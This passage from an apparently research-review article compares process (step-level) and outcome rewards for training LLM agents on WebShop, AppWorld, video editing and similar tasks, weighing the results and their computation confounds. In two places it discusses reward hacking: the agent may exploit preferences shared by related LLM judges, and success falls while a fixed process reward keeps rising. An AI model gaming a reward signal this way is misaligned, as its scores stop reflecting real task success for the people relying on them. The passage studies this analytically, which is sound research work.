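Reducing the judge's weight to zero raised the overall score from 0.334 to 0.447, compared with 0.413 for outcome-only training. Most of the lead over outcome-only training comes from Fine Cut, where the scores were 0.293 and 0.201. On the other three kinds of task, the averages were almost equal, at 0.568 and 0.559.

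Step-level credit should help most on the Fine Cut tasks. The untrained agent took 87 turns on them, compared with 15 to 22 on the others, and its episodes there mixed good and bad turns more evenly.

But Fine Cut is also the only kind of task scored entirely by a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The process judge was a different model from the same family, so the agent may have learned preferences that the two judges share. On the tasks scored by fixed formulas, the decayed reward lowered the Content Selection score by 0.017 and raised the Narrative Sequencing score by 0.052.

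Zhao, Cao and Hu chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. Developers working on another task would have to find their own schedule, and they would need a trustworthy outcome measure to do so. The researchers also trained each version only once, and the decayed version's episodes were about a quarter longer than those of outcome-only GRPO, so the runs didn't use equal computation.

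### Updated rewards or easier tasks?

iStar's agent finished its episodes in fewer turns as it trained, while the video agent took more. Updating offers a plausible explanation, since it would lower the scores of endless searching that never led to a purchase. The video judge kept rewarding evidence-gathering however badly the episodes ended. But the tasks differed too, and nobody has tried both kinds of reward on the same ones.

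*RSPO* helps separate the two explanations because its experiments used WebShop, as iStar's did. Liu, Guo and colleagues trained a reward model whose step scores add up to the outcome, then kept it fixed. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on those scores alone, success rose and then fell while the process reward kept climbing. A fixed reward can therefore fail on WebShop too, so the task alone doesn't explain iStar's success there. However, iStar also used the outcome reward, so updating the reward model may not account for the whole difference.

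Two other results fit the same explanation. In *RLAnything*, agents that operate a computer's graphical interface did better with an updated step-level reward model alone than with verifiable outcome rewards. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), the language model that simulated the user and the tools also provided the turn rewards. These rewards lowered Qwen3-4B's score on multi-turn tasks from 35.62 to 33.00. The paper calls its way of crediting turns naive because it didn't compare the rewards with a baseline.

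Liu, Guo and colleagues use a fixed process reward to influence which attempts the main policy trains on, but keep it out of that policy's objective. They train a copy of the main policy on process rewards for three steps and let it attempt the tasks. They then replace the process rewards on its attempts with outcome rewards and mix the best attempts into the main policy's training, where they make up an eighth of each batch.

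With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised WebShop success from 65.1 to 70.6 per cent over three runs. The batches were the same size as in ordinary GRPO, but training the copy takes extra computation. A control that trained the copy on outcome rewards, with everything else unchanged, reached 64.1 per cent, so the extra training alone did not produce the gain. Of these agent studies, this one comes closest to comparing process and outcome rewards with equal computation. The 6.5-point gap between the two is only moderate evidence, because there were only three runs and the standard deviations are above 4 points.

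### More attempts instead of step rewards

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that outcome-only training for agents often fails because it uses too few attempts per task to produce both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts is mixed is

$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If an agent solves a task 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of its independent attempts succeeds is 34 per cent with eight attempts and 81 per cent with 32.

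In AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate everyday apps. Training Qwen3-14B there with outcome rewards and 32 attempts per task raised its success rate on the standard test from 22.8 to 79.5 per cent, with the same limits on turns and text. Using eight attempts instead of 32 lowered the result by 16.4 points. Giving partial credit for passing some of the final tests lowered it by 1.8 points, so a denser reward didn't help once there were enough attempts.

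The runs with eight attempts used a quarter as many episodes, so some of the 16.4 points may be due to having less training data. Partial credit is also a single reward for the final result, and Pu and colleagues did not test rewards for individual steps. But iStar, *RSPO* and the video-editing study all used eight attempts per task, so their outcome-only baselines may have learned little from the hardest tasks, where step rewards could help most.
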